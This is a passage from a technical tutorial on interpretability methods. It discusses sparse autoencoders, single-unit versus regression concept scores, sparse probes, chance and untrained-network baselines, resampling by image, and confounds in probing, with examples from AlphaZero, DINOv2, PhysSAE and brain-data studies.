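A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features. For each feature, it computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. It then reconstructs the layer's activations by multiplying each feature's activation by that feature's fixed direction and adding the results. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping few features active, either through a penalty or, in the TopK type, by keeping only the k largest activations. Setting weak activations to zero can remove interference that remains in any plain weighted sum, so a feature could in principle match a concept better than a linear probe does.

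The features that sparse autoencoders learn rarely match single neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82 per cent of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

If superposition hides matches between networks, replacing neurons with sparse autoencoder features should raise the scores. Longon and colleagues first tested this on pairs of toy networks that compressed 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They compared neurons by the mixture of shared features each one held, and almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5. Switching to sparse autoencoder features sharply raised the one-to-one scores for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered them for the pair with 8, perhaps because those two networks had kept different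 features.

Among image classifiers, one-to-one scores rose at both layers tested between two vision transformers, but fell at the middle layer and rose at the deep one between two ResNet-50s. Regression generally improved when sparse autoencoder features predicted the other network's neurons, but not when they predicted its features, probably because the errors of the two autoencoders add up. The features also predicted human brain responses better than the neurons did, by 13.9 per cent for ResNet-50 and 3.5 per cent for the transformer.

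Liu and colleagues found a similar gain in most of their comparisons of DINO with CLIP. This is weaker evidence because they trained the autoencoders jointly and rewarded each network's features for reconstructing the other network's activations, which itself produced some of the gain.

### Reading the two scores together

The scores for the best single unit and the regression are more informative together than separately, as long as both are measured on held-out images and on the same scale.

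| Best single unit | Regression | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | One unit tracks the concept |
| Low | High | The layer contains the concept, spread over several units |
| Low | Low | The concept is absent, its coding is non-linear, or there is too little data |
| High | Low | The regression has overfitted, or its penalty is too strong |

If the unit is a neuron, the last row points to a fault in the fitting. A single neuron is a weighted sum of the layer's neurons in which all the others have zero weight, so a good regression should find it.

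Two low scores are much harder to interpret. Suppose one neuron is active on blue patches and another on striped ones, and the concept is "blue or striped, but not both". If all four combinations are equally common, the concept has zero correlation with each neuron and with every weighted sum of the two, even though their activations determine it. A small non-linear model would be able to predict the concept from these activations, which would show that the layer contains the information but not in a linearly readable form. Heavy superposition can also produce two low scores, as with the 1,000 features in 100 neurons.

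One can check whether the regression had too little data by refitting it on more and more images. If the held-out score is still rising at the largest number of images, it's too early to conclude that the layer lacks the concept.

### Fragmented concepts in a vision transformer

Mencattini and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 3,072 features on DINOv2's patch activations for ADE20K, a collection of scenes whose pixels carry labels from 150 classes. The best single features reached only about 57 per cent of a linear probe's F1. A class was often split across several features. For example, the feature that best matched "grass" or "ceiling" could be inactive in the middle of the region, where other features were active instead.

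The basic score, concept F1, uses only the images that contain a given class. A feature counts as active on every patch where its value is above zero. For each class, F1 measures how well a feature's active patches match the patches of the class. The final score is the highest F1 among all the features, averaged over the classes. Because images without the class don't count, a "grass" feature that is also active on carpets isn't penalized for carpets in images without grass. The score can therefore be high even when a feature is too broad. Chance also raises the score slightly, because the same patches are used to choose the best feature and to score it.

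A class can also score low because it is hard to decode from DINOv2's activations. The normalised F1 allows for this by dividing the best feature's F1 by that of a linear probe trained on the same activations. A feature F1 of 0.40 and a probe F1 of 0.80, for example, give a normalised F1 of 50 per cent. The average includes only classes on which the probe's F1 exceeds 0.6, so it doesn't cover classes that the probe decodes badly. Without this restriction, a class with an F1 of 0.04 for the feature and 0.05 for the probe would score 80 per cent.

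The table shows results for the TopK type of autoencoder, with the share of variation in the activations that it rebuilds (R²). "Spatial" is a new version designed to reduce fragmentation.

| Features active per patch | Standard: R² | Standard: normalised F1 | Spatial: R² | Spatial: normalised F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 45.1% | 67.0% |
| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
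| 256 | 91.2% | 48.0% | 69.1% | 57.3% |

Allowing more features to be active improves the reconstruction but worsens the single-feature match. The effect is larger for the standard ReLU type, whose normalised F1 falls from 51.5 to 27.8 per cent over the same range.

A standard sparse autoencoder treats each patch separately, so shuffling an image's patches would not change its training objective. The spatial version has one group of features for content that neighbouring patches share and another for local detail. A penalty discourages the first group from changing between neighbours and the second from staying the same. With 16 active features, the spatial version raised normalised F1 for all four types of autoencoder tested. On a second collection, COCO-Stuff, it raised the score by 1.4 to 7.1 points without new tuning.

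Both versions used the same network and labels, and only the units differed. The best-unit score therefore depends on how researchers find the units as well as on what the layer contains. The spatial version's shared features also draw on 12 neighbouring patches, while the probe uses one patch at a time. This extra input probably explains only a small part of the gain, because adding the penalty still raised normalised F1 by a median of 6.5 points in a variant whose features use only their own patch.

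Mencattini and colleagues also report region coherence, which uses all the features together. They take pairs of patches from the same image and compute the cosine similarity between the patches' feature activations. Then, comparing pairs the same distance apart, they subtract the average similarity between labelled regions from the average within a region and multiply by 100. Matching the distances matters because nearby patches are more alike and more often belong to the same region. For the TopK type with 16 active features, region coherence rose from 15.5 to 25.9.

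High coherence doesn't require a good match with any concept, however. With a spatial penalty a hundred times stronger than the one adopted, coherence rose again but normalised F1 fell sharply.

A larger dictionary of features may not provide a single feature that matches the concept. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), larger sparse autoencoders may learn narrower, composed concepts instead of just adding ones that smaller versions lack. If "grass" split into "lawn" and "long grass", each feature would miss some of the grass.

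A layer has far more combinations of units than single units. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) sets an upper limit on the number of concepts by counting the available sets of units. With 3,072 units, at most 3,072 concepts can each have their own unit, but up to about 4.7 million can each have a distinct set of one or two. A particular concept may still not match any of these sets, because the units in a set also have to be active together where the concept is present.

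### One feature against the whole layer in PhysSAE

*PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar, 2026) reports both kinds of score for networks that solve equations from physics. Each network takes a position and a time and outputs the solution at that point, such as the height of a wave. The concepts are quantities such as the solution's steepness. The researchers computed them from independent reference solutions, because the last layer would too easily predict anything derived from the network's own output.

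They recorded the 128 neurons of the last hidden layer at 20,000 points and trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features. For each concept, they report the largest absolute correlation with any one feature, and the R² of a ridge regression on all the neurons. They computed both scores on a held-out fifth of the points. Because the split was random, the held-out points have close neighbours among the training points, but a regression with 128 weights can overfit 16,000 points only slightly.

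The two scores differ most clearly for the Burgers equation, which describes a wave that steepens into a shock. The best single feature has an absolute correlation of 0.41 with the steepness of the shock, so it accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation (0.41 squared). The regression on the whole layer has an R² of 0.85, so it accounts for 85 per cent. In the Fisher–KPP equation, a model of spreading populations, a single feature has, by contrast, an absolute correlation of 0.98 with the steepness of the moving front and accounts for 96 per cent of the variation.

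Some concepts need two features because a feature's activation can't be negative. One of the equations has a solution whose real part takes both positive and negative values. The best single feature gave an R² of 0.35 for this real part. Adding the feature most strongly correlated in the opposite direction raised it to 0.79, while adding the best one of the same sign gave 0.40 and a random one 0.39. The layer represents this concept well, and the low single-feature score comes from the autoencoder's design. For the individual terms of the equations, Patil and colleagues correlate features with each term's absolute value but use regression to predict the signed term, so the correlation and regression scores have different targets.

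The best-feature scores also depend on the autoencoder's settings. About 170 features were active at a typical point, which is not very sparse. In one Burgers network, a stronger penalty reduced the number of active features from 177 to 68 and raised the average best correlation across concepts from 0.57 to 0.66. Retraining the autoencoder from another random seed changed the best features considerably. For Burgers, the old and new best features for the same concept had an average correlation of 0.52.

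### Probes limited to k neurons

A concept can also be matched by a group of units smaller than the whole layer. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied such groups in language models, using probes limited to k neurons. Plotting the held-out score against k shows how widely a concept is spread across the layer. Two invented concepts illustrate this, both with uncorrelated neurons. The first depends equally on 25 neurons. The second has a weight of 0.8 on one neuron and 0.1 on each of 36 others, as in the lasso example.

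| Neurons allowed (k) | Correlation, evenly spread concept | Correlation, one strong neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A full regression gives both concepts a perfect score, so only the curve reveals the difference.

Choosing the neurons is hard because a layer of 512 neurons has about 290 billion possible sets of five. A quick method keeps the k neurons with the largest mean activation differences, positive or negative. This can select several near-copies and miss a neuron that is only useful in combination, such as the one that cancels the blue jay's head. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also start with a larger probe and repeatedly drop the neurons with the smallest weights, refitting each time. For small k, they first filter the neurons, then use an algorithm that finds the provably best set among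 those left.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" used sparse probes, which predict a feature from a small number of neurons, to study more than 100 features of text in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers often represented features such as particular compound words through small groups of polysemantic neurons, which each respond to several unrelated features. Middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broader properties, such as whether a text is in French. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but as models grew, some features split into finer ones and others hardly changed.

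The kind of error can help explain a low score at small k. Many false alarms suggest that the neurons are polysemantic or represent something broader than the concept, while many misses suggest that they represent something narrower, such as French nouns instead of French.

### When to prefer a single unit and when a regression

A match with a single unit is easy to inspect, because researchers can look at the patches where the unit is active and see where the match fails. It is also easy to intervene on. Patil and colleagues removed a feature by subtracting its direction, multiplied by its activation, from the layer. When they removed the best feature for a concept, 48 to 49 per cent of the change in the solution occurred in the fifth of the points where the concept was strongest. For other features with a similar overall effect, the figure was 21 to 26 per cent. With a regression, it is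 less clear what to remove, because very different weights can give almost the same predictions.

Ordinary neurons may be better units than the superposition account suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons inside a language model's layers give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features do. This may be because these layers apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons more likely than arbitrary directions to have a meaning of their own.

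The main argument for regression is that it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If we replaced a layer's 512 neurons with 512 independent mixtures of them, least squares would make the same predictions, but the best single unit could change completely. Ridge regression's predictions also stay the same if the axes are rotated. The lasso's predictions can change under rotation because its penalty favours concepts that line up with a few neurons, so RSVC's regression score still depends partly on the axes.

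How much this matters varies with the layer. In the mixing test by Kapoor and colleagues, the choice of axes had a detectable effect in ResNet-18 but not in vision transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. No operation there singles out individual neurons the way a layer's non-linear function does, so a low best-neuron score in the residual stream is only weak evidence that the concept is missing.

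## What score would chance, the raw image or an untrained network give?

A probe that gets 90 per cent of held-out patches right on "sky" does no better than always answering "no" if only one patch in ten shows sky. Even a much higher score may have little to do with the network, because the average colour of a patch is already a good guide to whether it shows sky. Predicting a concept from the network it came from gave a practical ceiling for the score. Researchers also need a floor, which they can get by computing the same score in set-ups where their favoured explanation can't apply.

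| Comparison | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random numbers in place of the concept | A fault in the procedure gives any target a good score |
| Arbitrary labels that repeat for each word, species or photograph | The probe recognises the item and memorises its label |
| The raw image, or simple measurements of it | The concept was easy to read before the network did anything |
| The same network with random weights | The network's design makes the concept readable without training |
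| Shuffled images, with the whole search repeated | One of many units matches by luck |

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used several of these comparisons to study AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it couldn't have picked up human concepts from human examples or labels. The main body of its network has 20 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 activations, 256 for every square of the board.

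The concepts are formulas applied to a chess position. The researchers took 93 from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, including its scores for king safety and the whole position. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether the player to move is in check.

They collected the positions from 100,000 recorded human games and removed duplicates. For the graded concepts, they drew 100,000 positions to fit the probes, 30,000 to choose the penalty and 30,000 for the test. The probe was a lasso regression, and they chose its penalty, λ, separately each time from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01. For yes-or-no concepts, they used a logistic version, whose output stays between 0 and 1, and balanced the data so that half the positions had the concept. They scored graded concepts by R² and yes-or-no concepts by twice the accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 1.

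They repeated this for every layer at many points during a million training steps. This gave a map for each concept, with the layer on one axis and the training step on the other. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), notes that each map includes two baselines. Layer 0 is the raw board, and step 0 is the network with random weights. As a third baseline, the researchers replaced the concept with random numbers.

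| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score | Very low R² early in training; above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps onward |
| Opponent threatens mate in one move | Accuracy rises throughout the trained network |
| Stockfish's score for threats | R² peaks in an early layer of the trained network, then drops sharply |
| Number of pieces on one side | Easy to predict everywhere, including from the raw board |
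| Own pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | Low R² even at its peak |

A probe can count one side's pieces from any layer, but it does equally well from the raw board, so this is no evidence of what AlphaZero learned. Stockfish's overall score is harder to predict from the raw board or the untrained network than from the trained one, so training must have made it easier to extract. The network computes every layer from the input, so a layer can make information about the current position easier to extract but cannot add any.

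A second training run gave very similar maps. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference in the number of each kind of piece. After about 128,000 training steps, each piece's weight in this prediction had settled close to its conventional chess value.

A sparsity penalty can make the raw-input baseline too low. McGrath and colleagues found that the difference between the two sides' piece counts became predictable only after training, even though it can be computed from the raw board by adding one for each of the player's pieces and subtracting one for each of the opponent's. They attribute this to the sparsity of their probes, and a rough calculation supports them. The input has a separate zero-or-one entry for each kind of piece on each square. Leaving out the kings and the two rows where pawns can't stand, there are 304 entries per side, so the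 weights that give the exact difference have absolute values totalling 608. With λ at 0.003, they add 1.8 to the quantity being minimised. Always predicting equality adds only about 1 if the sides typically differ by one piece, so it would score better than the exact weights. For one side's count, the exact weights add 0.9, which is small compared with the variation in a number that starts at 16 and falls during the game. Ordinary least squares has no such penalty and would have found the difference in the raw board.

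A probe's largest errors can also be informative. In 12 of the worst predictions of Stockfish's overall score, the probe favoured White too much, and each time White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula doesn't need to account for such a capture because Stockfish looks further ahead during exchanges, but AlphaZero's network apparently does account for it.

McGrath and colleagues don't think any particular R² proves that a concept is present, and they find sharp jumps in R² between layers or training steps more convincing than any single value. A low score may come from the sparse probe. If a layer marks a queen in danger by an activation at the queen's square, the probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often in danger. The score may also be low because the concept is partly subjective. For example, AlphaZero may detect the same threats as Stockfish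 but value them differently. A high score may come from a confound, and it doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

### Random targets and selectivity

The random target scored zero in every layer and at every step. This was almost certain to happen because each position had its own random number, so nothing the probe learned from the fitting positions could help it predict the test positions. A higher score would have revealed a serious error, such as test positions in the fitting data.

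A random target can't detect the leakage that occurs when similar examples fall on both sides of the split. McGrath and colleagues drew their positions at random instead of keeping all positions from a game on the same side. With an average of one fitting position per game, about two-thirds of the test positions would have had another position from the same game in the fitting data. Most of these would be many moves away, but the leakage could still have raised the scores of slow-changing features such as the pawn structure, while a random target would still have scored zero.

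Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well probes can learn arbitrary labels. They trained probes on the language model ELMo to predict each word's part of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Since the same words appear in the held-out sentences, a probe can do well by learning which tag goes with each word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

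| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger neural network is far better at memorising arbitrary tags. Its accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's activations represent parts of speech.

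The labels have to repeat for this to work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task only as assigning random labels to inputs. If every input had its own random label, accuracy on held-out data would be at chance, and selectivity would equal accuracy on the real task minus chance.

For bird photographs, one could assign each species an arbitrary yes or no label, train a probe on these labels, and test it on new photographs of the same species. If the probe predicts these labels nearly as well as it predicts "forked tail", it might be identifying forked tails by recognising the species.

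Position can also be a shortcut, since sky is usually at the top of a photograph. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether copying a model's internal state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed, which is more likely for states early in the chain. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by detecting position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so their predictions used more than position. For image patches, one could shuffle the "sky" labels among patches from the same place in the frame.

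Researchers can also scramble the input instead of the labels. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) rearranged the cells of a game board in the same way for every position.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74 per cent on arbitrary tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. It therefore appeared to be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due only to the probe. Activations that identify a word clearly also make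 its arbitrary tag easy to learn, so low selectivity may be partly due to the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations. This measure reflects the effort needed to learn the labels as well as the final accuracy, so memorising them makes the encoding longer.

### Untrained networks and simple image measurements

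A network with random weights can score well. Its layers still combine neighbouring pixels into thousands of different numbers, and a regression can often find a useful combination of them. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with random ones, a linear probe was still 96.3 per cent accurate on parts of speech, compared with 96.6 per cent for ELMo's second trained layer. But selectivity was 20.6 for the random layers and 31.4 for the trained one. They conclude that the probe on the random layers relied much more on recognising individual words.

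If an untrained network scores as well as the trained one, the concept is still linearly readable in the trained layer, but the claim that the network learned to represent it does not hold.

Some studies have reported that untrained networks match or beat trained ones at predicting activity in V1, the first area of the cortex to process what we see. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*, Leutenegger (2026) traces this kind of result, including one from Leutenegger's own earlier work, to how researchers prepare the brain data. The study uses two sets of brain scans, one of three people viewing 720 images and the other of eight people viewing 515. It mainly compares a small image classifier with untrained copies of the same network.

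One of its two scores is representational similarity, the correlation across image pairs between how much the network's responses to the two images differ and how much the brain's do. The table shows the untrained network's score minus the trained network's on single viewings of each image.

| Preparation of the brain responses | Three people | Eight people |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
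| Standardised over all of a person's scans | +0.030 | -0.012 |
| Standardised within each scanning session | +0.005 | -0.012 |

The untrained network scores clearly higher than the trained one on unstandardised data, but in the larger group it scores lower after either kind of standardisation. Every voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, has its own typical response. If these typical responses stay in the data, all the brain patterns share a common profile, and the measured difference between two images depends mostly on how strongly each one activates the area. The untrained network's responses varied in the same way, and more so than the trained network's. When Leutenegger removed the effect of overall strength from both the network data and the eight people's brain data, the untrained network went from 0.116 ahead of the trained network to 0.009 behind it.

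On the other score, which comes from ridge regression, the trained network was ahead in both collections. A regression fits a separate constant for each voxel, so a voxel's typical response can't affect the result. Pearson correlation between a unit and a concept also ignores such constants. Units' typical activations can more easily affect scores that compare whole patterns of activation between images.

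Untrained networks can also be set up in different ways. Some layers rescale activations using averages and spreads that they normally collect during training. Leutenegger tested untrained networks with these values left at their defaults and others with values computed from real images. In one person, the scores of the two kinds of network differed by 0.047 on representational similarity but only 0.002 on regression. Researchers should therefore say how they set up the untrained network. They should also use several sets of random weights.

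In V1, a much simpler baseline predicted activity better than either network. Leutenegger divided each image into a grid and recorded only the brightness and local contrast of each cell. With a four-by-four grid, these 32 numbers predicted V1 activity in the eight people with a median correlation of 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one, although each network supplied 512 numbers. In a later visual area that responds to objects, both networks predicted activity better than the simple measurements did.

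The baseline score depends heavily on which image measurements are used. In the three-person collection, brightness and contrast reached 0.106 and the trained network 0.086, but raw pixels scored at most 0.021. Anyone using only pixels as the baseline would have overrated the network. For "sky", a fair baseline would include at least the average colour and contrast of each patch and its position in the frame.

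### How many patches are there really?

A score also needs a margin of error. With n independent patches, the correlation between two unrelated lists typically misses zero by about 1/√n, or 0.035 for 800 patches. But 800 patches from 50 photographs aren't independent. The usual correction for N patches, with m from each image, is

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between patches from the same image. With 16 patches per image and ρ = 0.3, this gives 800 / (1 + 15 × 0.3), or about 145. The typical error rises from 0.035 to 0.083.

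The formula was designed for averages, and a Pearson correlation is in effect an average of the products (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄), so ρ should be the within-image correlation of these products. If the activations and the concept scores are unrelated, ρ is roughly the within-image correlation of the activations multiplied by that of the concept scores. For ρ to be 0.3, both correlations would need to be about 0.55, which is plausible for backgrounds such as sky or water. If both are 0.3, as they might be for tails, ρ is 0.09 and the effective number is about 340.

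Searching for the best unit further raises the score expected by chance. The table assumes that the effective number is 145, the candidates are independent, and none of them tracks the concept.

| Candidates | Average best correlation | Exceeded by chance one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 512 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A best match of 0.25 among 512 neurons is therefore no evidence of a real match. Real neurons are often correlated with each other, so the search amounts to fewer than 512 independent attempts, which lowers the chance level somewhat. Rare concepts can raise it. If only ten patches show a tail, one very large activation on one of them can produce a high correlation by accident. Measuring the chance level on the actual data is safer than relying on a formula.

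### Shuffling and resampling whole images

Gröger and colleagues measured the chance level for pairs of layers with a permutation test, which shuffles the images and repeats the whole search. With patches, a shuffle pairs all 16 of each image's concept scores with the activations from another image. If 20 of 999 shuffles produce a match score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (20 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.021.

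Shuffling the patches individually would treat all 800 as independent and make the chance level look too low. Shuffling whole images preserves the similarity between patches from the same image. If each patch also keeps its place in the frame, a score that comes only from sky being at the top will appear in the shuffled data too, so it won't look significant.

The chance level can be below zero. Suppose four images have concept scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and we predict each score by the average of the other three. The predictions are 3, 2.67, 2.33 and 2, so their correlation with the true scores is -1, because leaving out a higher score lowers the average of the rest. Pooling predictions from different cross-validation folds can cause a milder form of this problem. In Leutenegger's three-person collection, predicting the average score of the images used for fitting gave a correlation of -0.092.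 One person's scores for the networks were near zero, between -0.021 and 0.008, but still above the range that shuffling produced.

The bootstrap can put a margin of error on a score by recomputing it on many random resamples of the data. Here too, the unit to resample is the image. With 50 test images, each resample draws 50 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the patches of each image drawn. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the scores gives an interval. When comparing a trained and an untrained network, one should compute both scores on the same resamples and look at the difference, as Leutenegger does. Some images are harder for both networks, and this largely cancels out in the difference.

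It's best to resample only the test images and leave the fitted probe unchanged. Resampling before splitting the images into fitting and test sets can put copies of the same image in both.

These intervals cover only the choice of test images. They don't show how much the score would change if the network were retrained. Leutenegger had five training runs for each type of network, and even if all five show an effect in the same direction, the two-sided test used there can't give a p-value below 0.0625.

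### Choosing the match on one set and scoring it on another

As with extracted concepts, choosing the best unit on some images and scoring it on others avoids the inflated maximum. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that uses recordings of brain activity to identify which picture a person is looking at. The paper uses training images to choose which of 27 categories, such as food or clothing, best describes each of the model's neurons, then computes the correlations on held-out images.

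They also compared features predicted from brain recordings with features computed from the pictures, to see whether corresponding neurons had similar associations with the categories. This comparison used training images, so it needed a different control. The researchers shuffled the neurons to measure how similar the associations would be if neurons were paired at random. Corresponding neurons had more similar associations than shuffled ones in every part of the model, with similarity reaching 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

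Splitting the 50 photographs into two halves of 25 leaves each half with about 73 effective patches instead of 145, which raises the typical error of a correlation near zero from 0.083 to 0.12. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results recovers much of the lost precision. It also shows whether both halves yield the same unit. If they don't, several units may match about equally well, or none may really match.

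## Is the score due to the concept or to something that appears with it?

Testing on held-out images shows that a match isn't an accident of the images used for fitting. It doesn't rule out a confound, which is something that tends to appear with the concept and can earn a high score in its place. If the two go together in the whole collection, they also go together in the held-out part. Horses are an example, because photographs of them often show pasture. Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs breaks down like this:

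| | Pasture | No pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 160 | 40 |
| No horse | 40 | 760 |

The labels "horse" and "pasture" have a Pearson correlation of 0.75, so a unit that gives 1 on every pasture and 0 elsewhere also has a correlation of 0.75 with "horse". Its output matches the horse label on 92 per cent of the photographs, even though it is the same for a grazing horse and an empty pasture. A random split doesn't reveal the problem, because the correlation is about the same in both parts, and more photographs of the same kind only make the estimate more precise. Shuffling the labels would only show that 0.75 is far above chance, and high selectivity only shows that a probe isn't relying on memorised labels.

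### Correcting for a known confound

If the photographs also have labels for the confound, z, we can compute a partial correlation. It estimates how closely the activations a and the concept scores c go together when z is held constant:

r(a, c | z) = [r(a, c) − r(a, z) × r(c, z)] / √[(1 − r(a, z)²) × (1 − r(c, z)²)]

The numerator subtracts the correlation we would expect if the unit depended only on z. The table shows the formula's results for three noisy units, with r(c, z) = 0.75 as above.

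| What the unit follows | Correlation with "horse" | Correlation with "pasture" | Partial correlation with "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture only | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Both equally | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Horses only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

We get the same result by predicting both a and c from z and correlating the errors. With yes-or-no labels for pasture, this compares horses with non-horses separately among the pastures and among the other scenes, then pools the two comparisons. We therefore need the 40 empty pastures and the 40 horses elsewhere. If every horse stood on pasture and every pasture had a horse, the formula would divide zero by zero, and we would have to add images of horses in other places, such as beaches.

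The correction only works for confounds that researchers have thought of and labelled accurately. Suppose random mistakes in the pasture labels reduce their correlation with the truth to 0.8. The pasture unit's correlation with these labels drops to 0.64, and the correlation between the horse and pasture labels drops to 0.60. The unit's partial correlation with "horse" is then 0.35 instead of 0, although the unit still responds only to pasture. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a confound. Manes correlate with horses even more strongly than pasture does, but holding manes constant would remove part of the concept.

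With many labelled concepts, one can control for all of them at once by regressing the activations on all the labels together. *ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) did this with 256 concepts, using a language model to label every image for every concept. The paper compared each concept's regression direction with a simpler one, the difference between the average activations of images with and without the concept. On the same network, the typical overlap between the directions of different concepts (the root-mean-square cosine similarity) was 0.171 with the simpler method and 0.111 with regression.

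Zhou and Gerych then trained the network further to separate the directions. The separated directions detected their own concepts less well, with an average AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.907 for the simple differences without that training. This is as expected, because pasture does help to predict horses. A researcher who picks the method with the best held-out score may therefore be picking the one that uses confounds most. They also acknowledge that the regression controls only for concepts on their list.

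When two concepts overlap, the data can't show which one accounts for the activity that both predict equally well. Partial correlation attributes that activity to neither. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to whichever concept contributes more strongly. In a simulation with known causes, 500 images and 30 concepts, ICON's error at the second-to-last layer was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Partial R², which measures how much each concept adds to what all the others predict, had an error of 0.39 and needed about 5,000 images to become as accurate as ICON. But ICON's rule is still a convention, and it could attribute activity to "pasture" that is really due to "horse" if the network represents "horse" more weakly.

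### Probes trained without the concept

Researchers can correct only for confounds they have thought of. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurate a probe can be when it learns only from things that resemble the concept or appear with it. They didn't have to name those things to run the test.

They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and took activations from a late block, about 100,000 numbers per image. The concepts were 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, from Broden, the dataset made for Network Dissection. For each object, they trained a linear classifier on 50 images that contained it and 50 that didn't, then tested it on 100 of each, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. With so many activations and so few images, the classifier separated the training images perfectly for every concept.

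They then ran each classifier on more images without the object until it had wrongly detected the object in 50 of them. For "car", these false positives often showed roads and buildings. For each concept, they trained a second classifier to separate the false positives from the original 50 negative images, and tested it on the same images as the first. None of the second classifiers' training images contained the object, yet these classifiers were 74 per cent accurate on average across all the concepts, compared with 81 per cent for the first ones.

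A probe can be quite accurate without any examples of the concept, so its accuracy alone can't show that it responds to the concept. The two directions for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the normal classifiers for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a normal probe's predictive power comes from spurious correlations.

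The similarity is weaker evidence for this than the accuracy, because the two classifiers share their negative images and the first selects the positive images for the second. Even if the first classifier responded to real features of horses, such as long legs and a brown coat, its false positives would include deer and cows, and a classifier trained on them would still point in a similar direction. A more useful baseline would be the similarity between two normal classifiers for the same object, trained on different images.

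Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried subtracting the false-positive direction from the normal one:

v_cured = v − (v_fp · v) v_fp

Here v is the normal direction and v_fp is the false-positive direction, both scaled to length 1. In synthetic images generated to activate each direction strongly, those for the normal "car" direction showed vegetation and stretches of road, which were much less prominent after the subtraction. The subtraction may also remove real features that cars share with vans.

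### Replacing the background

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three checks to report alongside accuracy. The first, hard accuracy, is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random scenes that don't contain the concept. If a horse probe relies on pasture, it should fail when the horse stands in a kitchen. They repeated this comparison five times, and the standard probe's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.55, not far above guessing.

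The pasting itself may cause part of this fall, because cut-out objects have odd edges and their size and lighting may not match the new scene. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) controlled for this by also pasting objects onto backgrounds from other images of the same class. The images came from nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks.

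| Training | Original images | Background from the same class | Background from a random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

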